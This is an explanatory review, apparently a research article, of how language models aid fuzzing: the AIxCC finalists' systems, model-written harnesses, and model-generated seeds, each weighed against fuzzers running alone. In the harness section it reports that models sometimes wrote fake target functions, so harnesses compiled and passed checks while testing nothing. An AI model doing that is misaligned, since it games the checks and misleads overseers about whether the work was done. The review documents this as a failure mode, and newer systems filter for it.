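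lkmidas explains this design but gives no breakdown of the bugs found, because the post dates from about 12 hours before the results. The team had not believed that a system led by models would be effective, and lkmidas writes that the other finalists proved it very wrong. The post wishes in hindsight that the team had tried more innovative ideas, much as Fuzzing Brain regretted not doing more ordinary fuzzing.

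The team lost most of its patch points to a submission bug, according to its open letter, which Zhang and colleagues cite. The bug hardly affects this comparison, because the team's PoVs still counted.

#### Shellphish and Lacrosse

Shellphish spent little on models, though this may not have been intentional. Its best-known component, Grammar Guy, has a model write a grammar for the program's input format and extend it whenever coverage data reveals code that the fuzzer has not reached. Trail of Bits expected Grammar Guy to use a sizable part of Shellphish's model budget. Shellphish also used a model to annotate the source code, so that the fuzzer could tell which internal values count as progress, and used agents to write PoVs.

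According to Zhang and colleagues, Shellphish's post-mortem lists several system problems, including a wrongly configured model budget. That may be why Shellphish spent only $2,900 on models even though its system had so many uses for them. If so, its 28 bugs do not show what a design with cheap models can achieve, because parts of the system may not have run as intended.

Lacrosse updated a system it had first built almost ten years earlier, which ran hundreds of fuzzing agents under one central scheduler. The machine running that scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Lacrosse found only one bug, so we could learn almost nothing about the design from even a perfect breakdown of its results.

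### Crashes decided more than the designs did

Team Atlanta scored throughout the seven phases of the final, but several of its rivals did not. Trail of Bits made no further gains after the third phase, nor did Theori after the fourth. Besides the huge Wireshark task mentioned earlier, Theori's system may have had trouble clearing finished work, since it was still calling models for first-phase tasks during the third phase. Sheng and colleagues report that Fuzzing Brain's system submitted nothing after the fourth day and that the team never found out why.

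The timing matters because the three projects with deliberately easy bugs, which account for about half of the C bugs, appeared only from the third phase on. According to Zhang and colleagues, reasoning by models was most valuable in the first two phases. The systems led by models therefore ran when models could contribute most, but stopped before they could find many of the bugs that any reliable fuzzer would have found.

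That could account for the whole difference between Theori and 42-b3yond-6ug. Theori found seven fewer bugs in total and scored 26 points lower in C, which corresponds to at least 13 bugs. The later phases had more than enough easy C bugs to make up that difference. If its system had kept running, Theori might well have found them with its agents or with the ordinary fuzzers it kept as a backup.

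The results also don't show that agents are better and Theori was merely unlucky, because reliability depends partly on design. A system with thousands of simultaneous agent jobs has more ways to fail than one built from familiar tools, although the failures in AIxCC did not divide neatly between the two kinds of system. Lacrosse relied mainly on fuzzing and had the worst crash. Trail of Bits, which has a background in engineering, failed completely in the second exhibition round because of the length of a file name. Its system had processed only three of the 18 tasks, but succeeded on all of them when the team repeated the round later.

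Comparing the systems on only the first two phases would be fairer, since most of them were still working then. But it would leave fewer bugs to compare and would favor the models, because those phases contained more of the bugs that are hard for fuzzers to find.

Some teams also deliberately gave up certain bugs. Fuzzing Brain had used up its OpenAI credits in an exhibition round, mostly on harnesses that could not reach the vulnerable code. For the final, it switched off UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer everywhere and MemorySanitizer on projects with more than ten harnesses. It also capped model-driven bug finding at an hour per harness and sanitizer, and libFuzzer at half the task's time. As a result, neither its models nor its fuzzer could find bugs that only a disabled sanitizer can detect.

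The teams did not use the same models either. Carney's lists of each team's three most-used models include o3 for Theori and Team Atlanta, Claude Sonnet 4 for Trail of Bits and Shellphish, and the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for Fuzzing Brain. Differences in the teams' results could therefore be partly due to their models rather than their system designs.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably ran plain parallel fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. A contest with harder bugs and fewer breakdowns could have produced a different ranking.

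### Rerunning the systems on one platform

All seven teams published their code, but Chin and colleagues found it hard to reuse when they examined it for OSS-CRS, their platform for controlled comparisons. Every system was built for the competition's cloud environment, which no longer exists. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Three teams had released versions that run on a single machine, and Shellphish had published instructions for a local installation.

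Rerunning a whole system would still not show which part found a bug. None of the seven systems was designed for its components to be reused elsewhere, so a researcher who wanted to combine one team's fuzzer with another team's agent would have to rewrite one of them.

OSS-CRS tries to solve this by running each system or component in its own container. The containers cannot contact each other directly, but a separate service can pass seeds, PoVs and bug candidates between them. Researchers could use this platform to run BugBuster's fuzzers and RoboDuck's agents each alone and then both together, with and without exchanging seeds. This test would separate the effect of the design from the effect of a full disk, which the final did not do.

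Chin and colleagues' first results came from running the transferred Atlantis on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, where it found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them severe. This is good evidence that the system works outside the competition, but it doesn't measure what the system's models contributed.

Progress since then seems to have been gradual. In March 2026, the team wrote that all seven systems were largely unusable outside their original teams. By August, when Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented the work at the WOOT security conference, they said this only of most of the systems. In slides from 2026, Chin and colleagues also describe the published systems as largely unmaintained, so using them in experiments will require continued repairs.

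The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which has adopted the platform, reports a comparison of components for patching. According to OpenSSF, reviewers checked 630 AI-generated patches and found that 20 to 40% were wrong even though they passed every automatic test. Choosing among patches from several systems did at least as well as the best single component. A study of bug finding could use the same approach and would be easier to score, because an input either triggers the known bug or does not.

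### A leaderboard that changes only the model

Fuzzing Brain's public leaderboard instead keeps the system fixed and changes the language model. Sheng and colleagues built it from 36 exhibition-round tasks, 16 in C and 20 in Java. In each run, one model writes all the PoVs and patches. The system runs on a single machine for at most an hour and receives static analysis results and the harness that leads to the bug.

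These conditions remove several problems of the final. A full disk on one task cannot disrupt the next, no model calls go to harnesses that cannot reach the bug, and every model gets the same time. If one model finds many more bugs than another, the difference must come from the model or from chance. Repeated runs could reduce the effect of chance.

The ranking is less suitable for measuring bug finding because it uses the competition's points. A PoV earns two points and a patch earns six, so a model that finds and fixes six bugs would score 48 and rank above one that finds 20 but fixes only one, which would score 46. Readers interested in discovery need a separate count of PoVs. They also need to know which PoVs came from libFuzzer, since a ranking of models could otherwise include bugs that no model helped to find. The organizers have released their own model benchmark, CRUMBS, in DARPA's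 archive of the competition.

The leaderboard compares models with one another, so it does not show what a system gains from having a model at all. Adding an entry in which libFuzzer runs alone on the same 36 tasks would test this. If the one-hour limit applies to each task, the run would take at most 36 hours on one machine, with no model fees. It would also provide the missing comparison for Fuzzing Brain's claim about the exhibition rounds, by showing how many of the bugs credited to models its basic fuzzer could have found alone.

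## Who gets the credit when a model writes the harness and a fuzzer finds the bug?

If a model writes the harness and a fuzzer supplies the inputs, removing either one loses every bug. So a leave-one-out ablation gives each full credit for every bug, and the Shapley value splits the credit for each bug evenly between them, however good the harness was. A more useful comparison is with what the same fuzzer would have found using an existing human-written harness or one from an older automatic generator.

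By this standard, model-written harnesses have exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, mostly in code or sequences of calls that earlier harnesses left out. One of the strongest recent systems only matches the coverage of good human-written harnesses.

### How a model writes a harness

Google's OSS-Fuzz team has used language models to write harnesses since 2023. Google (2024) describes four steps that a developer would otherwise carry out: (1) draft a harness, (2) fix the compilation errors, (3) run it and fix obvious mistakes, and (4) run it for longer and work out what caused each crash. Google's tool, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, at first handled only the first two steps and later handled all four.

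Before any of this, someone has to choose which functions to test. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, describe QuartetFuzz, a system built by a group that includes members of the Fuzzing Brain team. Its agent reads a project's existing harnesses, works out which features they cover, and proposes five to ten others, such as parsing a particular image format. It then looks for public functions that lead to each feature's core code and scores each function *f* by the risky code it can reach:

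danger(*f*) = Σ unsafe(*g*) / *d*(*f*, *g*)

The sum runs over every function *g* within 20 calls of *f*. Here unsafe(*g*) counts the pointer accesses and memory operations in *g*, and *d*(*f*, *g*) is the number of calls between the two functions. A function with 12 such operations three calls away adds 4 to the score. The system keeps the five highest-scoring features. The distances come from a static call graph, so even the choice of target uses both a model and a classical tool.

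Next, the model drafts the code. According to Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) in *PROMEFUZZ*, a harness has to compile, call the library's functions validly, and explore much of the library. Valid calls are difficult because many of a library's rules are unwritten. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 85 C functions and found that examples of other code calling the function helped most. With such examples and the right header files, the models succeeded on 62 functions on average, compared with 48 when they had little more than the function's declaration.

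If the draft doesn't compile, the model reads the error messages and tries again. The system then checks that the harness calls the target function, survives a short run and increases coverage. Useless code can pass some of these checks. When a model could not find the right function, it sometimes wrote a fake one that compiled but tested nothing. When given the least information, DeepSeek V3.2 seemed to write 61 harnesses successfully, but 24 of them contained fakes. Yang and colleagues now reject any harness that defines its own copy of the target function, although this check would not catch an invented helper function.

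### Early results against human-written harnesses

OSS-Fuzz is a good place to test model-written harnesses because it has run human-written ones for years. Google reports 26 new vulnerabilities found with AI-generated or AI-enhanced harnesses, in projects that already had hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. Across 272 C and C++ projects, the new harnesses covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code. According to SC Media, all 26 cases used code-bison, an early Google coding model, so this work did not require a very capable model.

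Google describes two of the bugs in enough detail to compare them with earlier fuzzing. One, in the encryption library OpenSSL, was probably about two decades old, and Google believes that no existing human-written harness could have exposed it. The other was in cJSON, a small library for JSON data, in a function that already had a human-written harness. The model's harness presumably used the function differently. Google points out that flags and settings can change how a program behaves, so a line can still contain an undetected bug after a fuzzer has executed it. In the blog post, Google does not say how many of the other 24 bugs were in code that had already been fuzzed.

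Neither example shows that writing the harness required a model. OpenSSL's developers could probably have written one, but apparently nobody had. The model reduced the effort of writing harnesses enough to cover code that people had not got around to.

PromptFuzz (2024) repeatedly varies the prompt to get harnesses that combine a library's functions in new ways. According to Sheng and colleagues, it reached 1.61 times as many branches as the OSS-Fuzz harnesses on 14 libraries. It reported 44 crashes, 13.6% of them false. *Scheduzz* (2025) has a model extract rules about which calls are valid and sensible, then generates many harnesses and divides the fuzzing time among them. It covered more code than a collection of handwritten harnesses and two other recent techniques, and found three vulnerabilities in well-tested libraries. Higher coverage makes it plausible that the new harnesses found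 bugs the old ones could not, but doesn't show which ones.

### Bugs in features that nobody had fuzzed

Sheng and colleagues ran QuartetFuzz with 115 harnesses, five for each of 23 open-source projects. Each harness had a ten-hour limit and started without seeds. The system produced 37 bug reports, and adding model-written seeds for four of the projects produced five more. Maintainers have fixed or confirmed 29 of the 42 and rejected two, while 11 await review. Writing the harnesses cost about $300 in model fees. If the pending reports are all real, that is less than $9 per bug, not counting the five that needed seeds.

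Since the system avoids features that existing harnesses cover, most of these bugs are probably in code that fuzzers had rarely or never reached. The paper doesn't confirm this for each bug, and a newly targeted feature can share code with one that was already covered. Four of the bugs were in Ghidra, a tool for analyzing compiled programs, and GraalJS, a JavaScript engine. Neither project was in OSS-Fuzz.

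A bug found in the Unicode library ICU shows how much the harness can matter. ICU can build a text converter from rules that a user supplies. If the rules are faulty, construction stops early and leaves some pointers unset, and the cleanup code then tries to free them. Before writing the harness, an agent studied how programs create and dispose of these converters and cited the relevant source lines. Sheng and colleagues say this research enabled the model to write a harness that triggered the bug. A fuzzer could have produced faulty rules by itself, but it needed a harness that passed them to the right function.

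The fuzzer's share of these finds is also uncertain. Before a harness passes QuartetFuzz's checks, the agent writes inputs meant to break it, and these can trigger real bugs in the library. Sheng and colleagues report 81 crashes from these inputs and a ten-minute test run combined, but don't say how many came from each. The model may therefore have written both the harness and the triggering input for some of the bugs.

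HarnessAgent, a system by Yang and colleagues, writes harnesses for almost any function, including internal ones. Using GPT-5-Mini, it succeeded on 202 of 243 functions, each from a different OSS-Fuzz project, within three attempts. With the same model, OSS-Fuzz-Gen succeeded on 133, about as many as a simple loop that only returned error messages to the model. After an hour of fuzzing, 75% of HarnessAgent's harnesses had increased coverage of their target function. None had found a real bug, because every crash came from a mistake in the harness.

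A larger search using HarnessAgent found 15 real bugs, 11 of which maintainers have fixed. In each of 11 projects, a model selected up to 300 functions for their relevance to security. HarnessAgent wrote 1,854 working harnesses, and the researchers fuzzed each for an hour, which works out to one bug per 124 hours of fuzzing. QuartetFuzz's harnesses found about one per 33 hours, even if they used their full budget. The projects and models differed, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that choosing a few promising features can work better than covering hundreds of functions.

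Credit for HarnessAgent's 15 bugs is harder to assign. The system compiles each new harness by temporarily putting it in place of an existing one, so the projects already had harnesses. Yang and colleagues don't report whether those existing harnesses had ever reached the faulty functions.

Fuzzing Brain has also used model-assisted harnesses outside the competition, on projects it says it chose partly because their existing fuzzing had gaps. The team found three bugs in the Java version of Avro, a data format, and all three are now fixed. In two, a negative size made the program request far too much memory. In the third, a compressed file could expand until memory ran out.

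### Where a human-written harness already exists

Sheng and colleagues made the most direct comparison between model-written and human-written harnesses. They chose 100 well-made harnesses from 39 OSS-Fuzz projects, hid them, and had three systems, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, write new harnesses for the same target functions. Each harness then ran ten times for ten minutes each, without seeds.

| Source of the harnesses | Working harnesses | Average line coverage | Average branch coverage |
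|---|---|---|---|
| Human developers | 100 | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| QuartetFuzz | 96 | 17.7% | 17.5% |
| PromeFuzz | 74 | 12.5% | 13.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 64 | 10.8% | 9.2% |

QuartetFuzz's harness covered clearly more lines than the human-written harness in 17 cases and clearly fewer in 11, counting a failed harness as zero coverage. The wins often came from harnesses that varied the library's settings or called more of its functions. In one loss, on the font library HarfBuzz, the developers' harness turned the input into a series of commands that used more than ten functions, while the model's harness performed a single operation.

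At $1.65 per harness, this is good value, but it does not show that a model finds more bugs than a developer. The researchers excluded any human-written harness that crashed within ten minutes, and they compared only coverage.

Repairing old harnesses gives better evidence about bugs. Sheng and colleagues used QuartetFuzz to review 586 human-written harnesses from 70 projects, all in regular use on OSS-Fuzz. The tool reported 53 as faulty, and maintainers have confirmed 45 of those. One HarfBuzz harness was missing one character, so the fuzzer's input never reached the function under test. Adding the character increased coverage 29-fold.

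Two harness repairs exposed bugs in the libraries themselves. Correcting the order of calls in an OpenSSL harness triggered a read past the end of a buffer in the code for DES, an old encryption standard. That bug was more than 25 years old. Adding a missing call to a harness for tidy-html5, which cleans up web pages, revealed a memory leak.

These two cases come close to a controlled test, because the project and the fuzzer stayed the same and only the harness changed. The old harnesses had run for years, while the researchers fuzzed the repaired ones for only a minute each, so the new discoveries must be due to the repairs rather than to more fuzzing. A developer who noticed the mistakes could have made the same corrections. Repairing harnesses is a useful but modest way to find bugs, since 53 faulty harnesses led to only two new ones.

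### What the ablations measured

Both groups removed parts of their systems, but they counted working harnesses, not bugs.

| System | Part removed | Effect on working harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| QuartetFuzz | Research into the library's rules | From 96 to 83 of 100 |
| QuartetFuzz | Inputs meant to break the harness | From 96 to 84 of 100 |
| QuartetFuzz | Call-graph tools | From 96 to 88 of 100 |
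| HarnessAgent | Tool for finding header files | Down 17 percentage points in C, 21 in C++ |
| HarnessAgent | Check for fake functions | Down 12 points in C, 18 in C++ |
| HarnessAgent | Sorting of compilation errors | Down 6 points in C, 8 in C++ |

The system around the model matters. Sheng and colleagues gave five models only the team's written principles, a tool for reading the code and a loop for fixing build errors. The best model produced 79 working harnesses, 17 fewer than the full system.

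The ablation understates the role of QuartetFuzz's call graph, which seems to be the least important part of the system. The researchers told the system which functions to target, so the ablation leaves out the choice of features, where the danger score matters most. They tested that choice separately on five projects. The five top-ranked features in each had yielded ten bugs in total. Another 25 harnesses, for the features ranked sixth to tenth, caused no new memory-safety crashes and ran out of memory twice. This supports the ranking, although the researchers picked these projects because their top-ranked features had yielded bugs, which favors the top ranks.

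An ablation that counts bugs would not be very expensive. One pass over the 23 projects takes about $300 in model fees and up to 1,150 hours of fuzzing, or about five days on the ten parallel workers that Sheng and colleagues used. Running a generator without a language model on the same projects would be even more informative, because it would show how many of the bugs needed a model.

### Crashes caused by the harness

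A bad harness can crash a healthy library, for instance by freeing the same memory twice. HarnessAgent found 15 real bugs but also produced 43 false crashes, so 74% of its crashes were false. Yang and colleagues trace the false crashes to harnesses that called an internal function before the library was in the right state, mishandled memory that the library owned, or passed invalid values, such as a wrong buffer size.

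Each of these harnesses had already passed a filter that required it to run for 60 seconds without crashing. The filter misses mistakes that take longer to show up. If applied literally, it also rejects any harness that triggers a real bug within the first minute.

QuartetFuzz filters more actively. The agent looks for weak points in its own harness, such as a missing size check or a skipped setup step, and writes an input to test each one. A debugger shows whether the input reached the target function. After a crash, the model judges whether the bug is in the harness or the library, and repairs the harness if needed. Of the 81 crashes, the system attributed 44 to its own harnesses and reported 37. Maintainers rejected two of those reports, so at least 46 of the 81 crashes (57%) were false positives.

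The table compares this with other generators, using figures that Sheng and colleagues collected from earlier papers and Yang and colleagues' results for HarnessAgent.

| System | Language model used | False crashes before filtering | False crashes after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEXZZER | No | 94% | Not given |
| AFGen | No | 53% | 5% |
| CKGFuzzer | Yes | 84% | Not given |
| PromeFuzz | Yes | 97% | 10% |
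| HarnessAgent | Yes | Not given | 74% |
| QuartetFuzz | Yes | 57% | 5% |

False crashes were thus a serious problem before language models wrote harnesses. AFGen reduced them about as well without a model, by tracing the conditions under which each function may be called. *FalseCrashReducer* (2025) applies a similar idea to OSS-Fuzz-Gen. According to *SAFuzz* (2026), OSS-Fuzz-Gen's harnesses often cause false crashes because they get the limits on valid inputs wrong, and FalseCrashReducer builds those limits into the harness.

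QuartetFuzz's 5% is provisional because it counts the 11 pending reports as real. The model could also have dismissed a real bug among the 44 crashes it attributed to its own harnesses, and maintainers would not have noticed because they never saw those crashes.

Maintainers bear much of the burden of false crashes. Sheng and colleagues contacted 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about AI-assisted harnesses, and 58% never replied. The maintainers who replied worried most about false reports, which earlier automated tools had sent them in large numbers.

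### The AIxCC tasks without harnesses

The five unscored tasks in the AIxCC final could have tested harness generation. Zhang and colleagues list them as FreeRTOS, lwIP, jt808, sms4j and OpenSSL, which also appeared in a scored task with 30 harnesses. The finalists do not seem to have published results for these five tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest harness generation as a subject for future competitions.

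SHERPA, the harness generator that came out of the competition, produced only nine successful harnesses in a later independent test, when Yang and colleagues ran it on their first set of 85 functions. It often reused a project's existing harness when it should have written a new one, and it failed to fix many build errors. The test did not suit SHERPA well, because it normally chooses its own targets.

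A future contest could score such tasks by giving the teams no harness and keeping a good human-written one for comparison. After the contest, the organizers could run the same fuzzer for the same time on each team's harness and on the human-written one. Bugs exposed only by the team's harness would count in the model's favor, and bugs exposed only by the human-written harness would count against it.

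## Do model-written seeds and input generators find bugs that fuzzing alone misses?

Model-written seeds and input generators find bugs that fuzzing alone misses, mainly when the fuzzer would otherwise start from poor seeds. In a controlled test on 115 known bugs, adding model-written seeds raised the number that the fuzzer AFL++ triggered within a day from 26 to 38. On a benchmark whose seeds people had chosen carefully, each of four fuzzers gained only two bugs out of 23. In another experiment, files that a model helped to find on the web worked better than files from model-written scripts. Much of the benefit seems to come from having good seeds, whatever their source.

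### From a format to a valid file

A model can write text formats directly, but most fuzzing targets need something else. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators*, found that 73% of the programs in FuzzBench, Google's benchmark for fuzzers, accept only non-text inputs such as images. Their system, G²FUZZ, works as follows:

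1. The model lists features of a file format, such as a type of compression that TIFF images can use.
2. For each feature, it writes a Python script that produces a file with that feature, usually with the help of an existing library. If the script fails, the model reads the error and tries again.
3. AFL++ mutates the resulting files.
4. When AFL++ stops finding new paths, the model changes one of its scripts, for example by adding another feature, and the new files join the corpus.

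A day of this costs less than 20 cents with GPT-3.5, because the model writes a few scripts and the fuzzer does the rest.

G²FUZZ gives the model little more than the name of the format. Other systems also give it information from the program being tested. SeedMind, an early example described in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Seed Generation in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024), shows the model how much code its inputs reached so that it can improve the script that generates them.

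*SeedSmith* (Zhu, Gritti and colleagues, 2026) aims the seeds at one suspicious function. An agent reads that function and the harness, then searches the code for a path from the harness to the function and for the conditions that would cause a crash. A cheaper model turns the agent's report into a script, with up to ten attempts and the harness's output as feedback. In the PDF library poppler, for example, the agent found that the code for ink drawings is meant to read a list of lists and leaves a null pointer wherever an entry isn't a list. It wrote a PDF with a number in place of one list, which crashed the program without any fuzzing.

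Besides starting seeds, a model can write grammars, dictionaries, inputs aimed at blocked branches, or custom mutators, which change existing inputs in ways that suit the format. In their comparison of the AIxCC finalists, Zhang and colleagues list four teams that used models on blocked branches: Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori and Shellphish. All but Theori, whose tool for this is called Branch Flipper, also used models to write starting seeds. The comparison does not show how many bugs the inputs for blocked branches led to.

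### A check that random mutation almost never passes

The compression format BZip2 shows what a script can do that mutation can't. A BZip2 file starts with the letters "BZh" and a digit from 1 to 9, followed by six fixed bytes that mark the start of a block. If a fuzzer filled these ten bytes at random, the chance of getting them all right would be

(1/256)³ × (9/256) × (1/256)⁶ = 9/256¹⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻²⁴

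Coverage feedback removes most of this obstacle if the program compares the bytes one at a time, as in LLVM's "HI!" example. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram and Padhye, 2026) reports this effect in the Java library commons-compress, where adding feedback to a generator of purely random bytes more than tripled the number of branches covered.

The checksum is a harder obstacle. Each block carries a 32-bit checksum of its uncompressed contents. If a mutation changes the contents, the old checksum has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of still matching, and feedback doesn't improve those odds. At that experiment's speed of about 127 inputs per second, a match would take 13 months on average, and the chance of one during a three-hour run is about 1 in 3,100. A script avoids the problem by calculating the correct checksum.

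Classical tools can sometimes get past such checks too. AFL++ has a mode that records the values a program compares and copies them into the input. How much a model adds therefore depends on how well the researchers configured the fuzzer it is compared with.

### The same fuzzers with and without the model's seeds

Zhu and colleagues tested SeedSmith on two sets of known bugs, Magma and ARVO. Magma puts old bugs back into newer versions of programs, and ARVO collects bugs that OSS-Fuzz found. Each fuzzer ran ten times for 24 hours on one processor core, with various starting corpora. The table gives the number of bugs each fuzzer triggered at least once.

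| Benchmark | Fuzzer | Usual seeds | Usual seeds plus the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magma (23 bugs) | AFL++ | 17 | 19 |
| Magma | FairFuzz | 8 | 10 |
| Magma | AFLGo (directed) | 15 | 17 |
| Magma | AFLRun (directed) | 20 | 22 |
| ARVO (115 bugs) | AFL++ | 26 | 38 |
| ARVO | AFLRun (directed) | 37 | 44 |

Only the seeds differ between the last two columns, so the gains must come from the model's seeds or from chance. Chance probably plays a large part in the ARVO results. Zhu and colleagues emphasize 16 bugs that the fuzzers triggered only with the model's seeds. But their detailed results also include eight bugs that the fuzzers triggered only without those seeds, so the two fuzzers' combined total rose only from 43 to 51.

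Most of these 24 bugs had an average time close to the 24-hour limit. Since a failed run counts as 24 hours, the fuzzer may have triggered many of them in only one or two of its ten runs. Among bugs with an average below 20 hours for at least one fuzzer, the model's seeds gained seven bugs and lost one, which is a smaller but more reliable gain. In three of the seven cases, the model's file crashed the program by itself, and in the other four the crash came only after mutation.

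The test was also easier for the model than a real search for bugs. The researchers told SeedSmith which function crashes, which AFL++ had no way to use. The bugs were also public, so the model may have seen descriptions of them in training. OSS-Fuzz had already found all the ARVO bugs, so "missed" here means that ten one-day runs on a single core did not find the bug.

Shellphish also used SeedSmith in the AIxCC final, together with a component that chose the suspicious functions. Zhu and colleagues report that its seeds directly triggered 20 targets and helped fuzzers reach seven previously unknown vulnerabilities, four of which no other team found. Shellphish's fuzzers might have found some of these vulnerabilities without the seeds.

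Two smaller experiments support the same conclusion. *Fuzzing* (2025), which presents the RANDLUZZ system, ran four directed fuzzers for 24 hours per bug on three sets of seeds. The fuzzers triggered crashes fastest when they started from the model's seeds. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Regression Test Generation* (2025), a model given no seeds reproduced the bugs linked to 11 of 24 code changes. The directed fuzzer WAFLGo, starting from human-chosen files, reproduced eight. A fuzzer that started from the model's inputs also did better than WAFLGo.

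### When good seeds already exist

Zhu and colleagues think the gain was larger on ARVO because its projects have fewer and less carefully chosen seeds than Magma's. In *SeedAIchemy*, Wen, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) tested the value of seeds more directly, with ten 24-hour runs of AFL++ on Magma for each of four starting corpora.

| Starting corpus | Average bugs triggered | Code coverage, compared with Magma's own seeds |
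|---|---|---|
| One file | 19.9 | 68% |
| Files from G²FUZZ's model-written scripts | 25.1 | 76% |
| Web files found with the help of a model | 33.9 | 91% |
| Magma's own seeds, chosen by people | 35.3 | 100% |

The model-written scripts closed about a third of the gap between a single file and a carefully chosen corpus, while files found on the web closed almost all of it. For the web files, the model only wrote search queries, such as one for PNG files that contain GPS data, at a cost of about six cents. Real files probably vary in ways that a model doesn't produce when asked for variety.

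The comparison is somewhat unfair to G²FUZZ. It is designed for non-text formats, but Magma also includes programs that read SQL, XML and PHP code. The test also used only its first batch of scripts, without the new ones it writes when fuzzing stalls. The web search may have had an unfair advantage, because it searched bug trackers for files that had caused crashes, and Magma consists of old bugs. Wen, Alzahrani and colleagues removed every file that crashed a program immediately, but files that nearly trigger an old bug could have remained. The two approaches may perform more similarly on new bugs than they do in the table.

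Simple seeds made without a model can provide much of the benefit of model-written ones. *ToFu* tested its fuzzer for LLM agents' tools with different parts removed, and the fuzzer found the fewest bugs when it started from an empty corpus. Replacing the model's seeds with ones generated by fixed rules caused the smallest drop, though it was still far larger than the variation between runs of the full system. Comparing model-written seeds only with an empty corpus would therefore have greatly overstated the model's contribution.

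Seeds also matter little when the program reads almost no structured input. *Hybrid Fuzzing with LLM-Guided Input Mutation and Semantic Feedback* (2025) reports a test on a program that measures OpenSSL's encryption speed. Over ten 24-hour runs, the model improved coverage by less than 1%, and neither the hybrid system nor AFL++ found a bug.

### Grammars, mutators and descriptions of interfaces

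Network protocols were one of the first areas where researchers combined language models with fuzzers. *APFuzz* (2026) describes an earlier system, ChatAFL, that uses a model to work out the grammar of a protocol's messages, add starting seeds, and write new messages when coverage stops growing.

A later test on industrial control protocols found little benefit from ChatAFL. *AFL-ICP* (2026) compared its own system with ChatAFL and with AFLNet, a protocol fuzzer that uses no language model. Its system covered about 12% more lines of code than ChatAFL and 13% more than AFLNet, so ChatAFL and AFLNet did about equally well. On one program, OpENer, ChatAFL covered slightly more branches than AFLNet but far fewer protocol states, probably because its messages mostly triggered error handling. This is a weak test of whether a language model helps, since ChatAFL works only on text-based protocols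 and most industrial ones are binary.

Syzkaller, a fuzzer for operating system kernels, needs a description of each system call and its arguments. *KernelGPT* (2024) used a language model to write such descriptions, and Syzkaller found 24 previously unknown bugs with them. Syzkaller's developers have since adopted some of the descriptions. As with harnesses, a person with enough time could have written these descriptions.

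A language model can also help when a grammar already exists. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) compared seeds generated at random from a grammar with seeds from a language model constrained by a grammar. AFL++ covered more branches when it started from the model's seeds, presumably because valid syntax alone doesn't make an input meaningful. The experiment used 100 seeds and five one-hour runs per method and did not count bugs.

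Models can also mutate inputs during fuzzing. *LLAMAFUZZ* (2024) uses a model to do this while AFL++ runs, and reports three Magma bugs that no other fuzzer in its test found. Zhu and colleagues also tested one of these bugs, SQL003. In their experiment, AFLRun triggered it with ordinary seeds in about 17 hours on average, and took longer when they added the model's seeds. AFLRun had the advantage of being given the bug's location. Still, whether a bug appears to require a model depends on which fuzzers were in the comparison.

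*Mut4All* (2025) uses language models to write compiler mutators based on old bug reports. Its developers tested each reduced version of the system by checking which of the confirmed crashes it could still reproduce. They compared stack traces, then inspected the matches by hand. This is more informative than comparing bug totals because it shows which bugs depend on a component, while a total can hide gains and losses that cancel out.

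Dictionaries have the least evidence behind them, little more than Team Atlanta's logs, which credit them with no crashes.

### More coverage doesn't always mean more bugs

Many of these studies mainly measure how much code a fuzzer reaches, which can be a misleading guide to how many bugs it finds. On ten programs from the UNIFUZZ benchmark, G²FUZZ with GPT-4 covered 35% more edges (jumps between blocks of code) than the strongest version of AFL++ and found 29% more bugs, but the gains in coverage and in bugs came from different programs.

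| Program | Edges, AFL++ | Edges, G²FUZZ | Bugs, AFL++ | Bugs, G²FUZZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg (video) | 22,099 | 34,218 | 0 | 1 |
| imginfo (images) | 2,189 | 3,825 | 0 | 0 |
| gdk (images) | 2,172 | 2,327 | 5 | 2 |
| pdftotext (PDF) | 7,434 | 7,921 | 25 | 49 |
| Six others | 10,311 | 11,351 | 81 | 91 |
| Total | 44,205 | 59,642 | 111 | 143 |

The video program ffmpeg accounted for 79% of the extra coverage but only one extra bug. In pdftotext, a 7% increase in coverage came with 24 extra bugs. Another version of AFL++ covered 11,257 edges in pdftotext, far more than G²FUZZ, but found only 28 bugs.

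Executing a faulty line often doesn't trigger the bug. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, fuzzers using ordinary seeds reached the faulty code behind one PDF bug within seconds but didn't trigger the bug in 24 hours, while the model-written seed triggered it immediately. A seed can therefore be more useful for finding bugs than its coverage suggests, and a seed that adds a lot of coverage may not help find any bugs.

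The table also counts distinct crashes, some of which may share a cause. G²FUZZ's advantage was much smaller on Magma, where researchers know which bugs are present. Of the six programs tested there, it tied with the best other fuzzer on four and found one more bug on each of the other two. It did better on current software, finding ten new bugs compared with five for the next-best fuzzer.

Vikram and Padhye studied whether a model can make the fuzzer's feedback unnecessary. They had a coding agent write input generators for seven Java programs, for about $8 to $13 each, and ran every generator for three hours. The agent's generators covered significantly more branches than human-written ones on four programs.

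The researchers also ran each generator without coverage feedback or mutation. Feedback increased coverage by at most 2% on average for the agent's generators, which could easily be chance, compared with 40% for the human-written ones. The agent seems to have already built into its generators most of what the fuzzer would have found by trial and error.

This approach failed on BCEL, a library for Java's compiled class files. The agent's generators covered 54% less code than the human-written one, which used BCEL's own functions to build valid class files. The agent's generators wrote the bytes directly, and the library rejected many of the resulting files early.

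Vikram and Padhye measured coverage, not bugs, so their results don't show that a fuzzer is unnecessary. A generator that produces only valid inputs may miss bugs in how a program handles slightly invalid inputs, which mutation is good at producing. The agent's generators also sometimes gave up variety for validity. One that wrote small programs to test a compiler had every function return a simple constant.

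### Does the fuzzer catch up?

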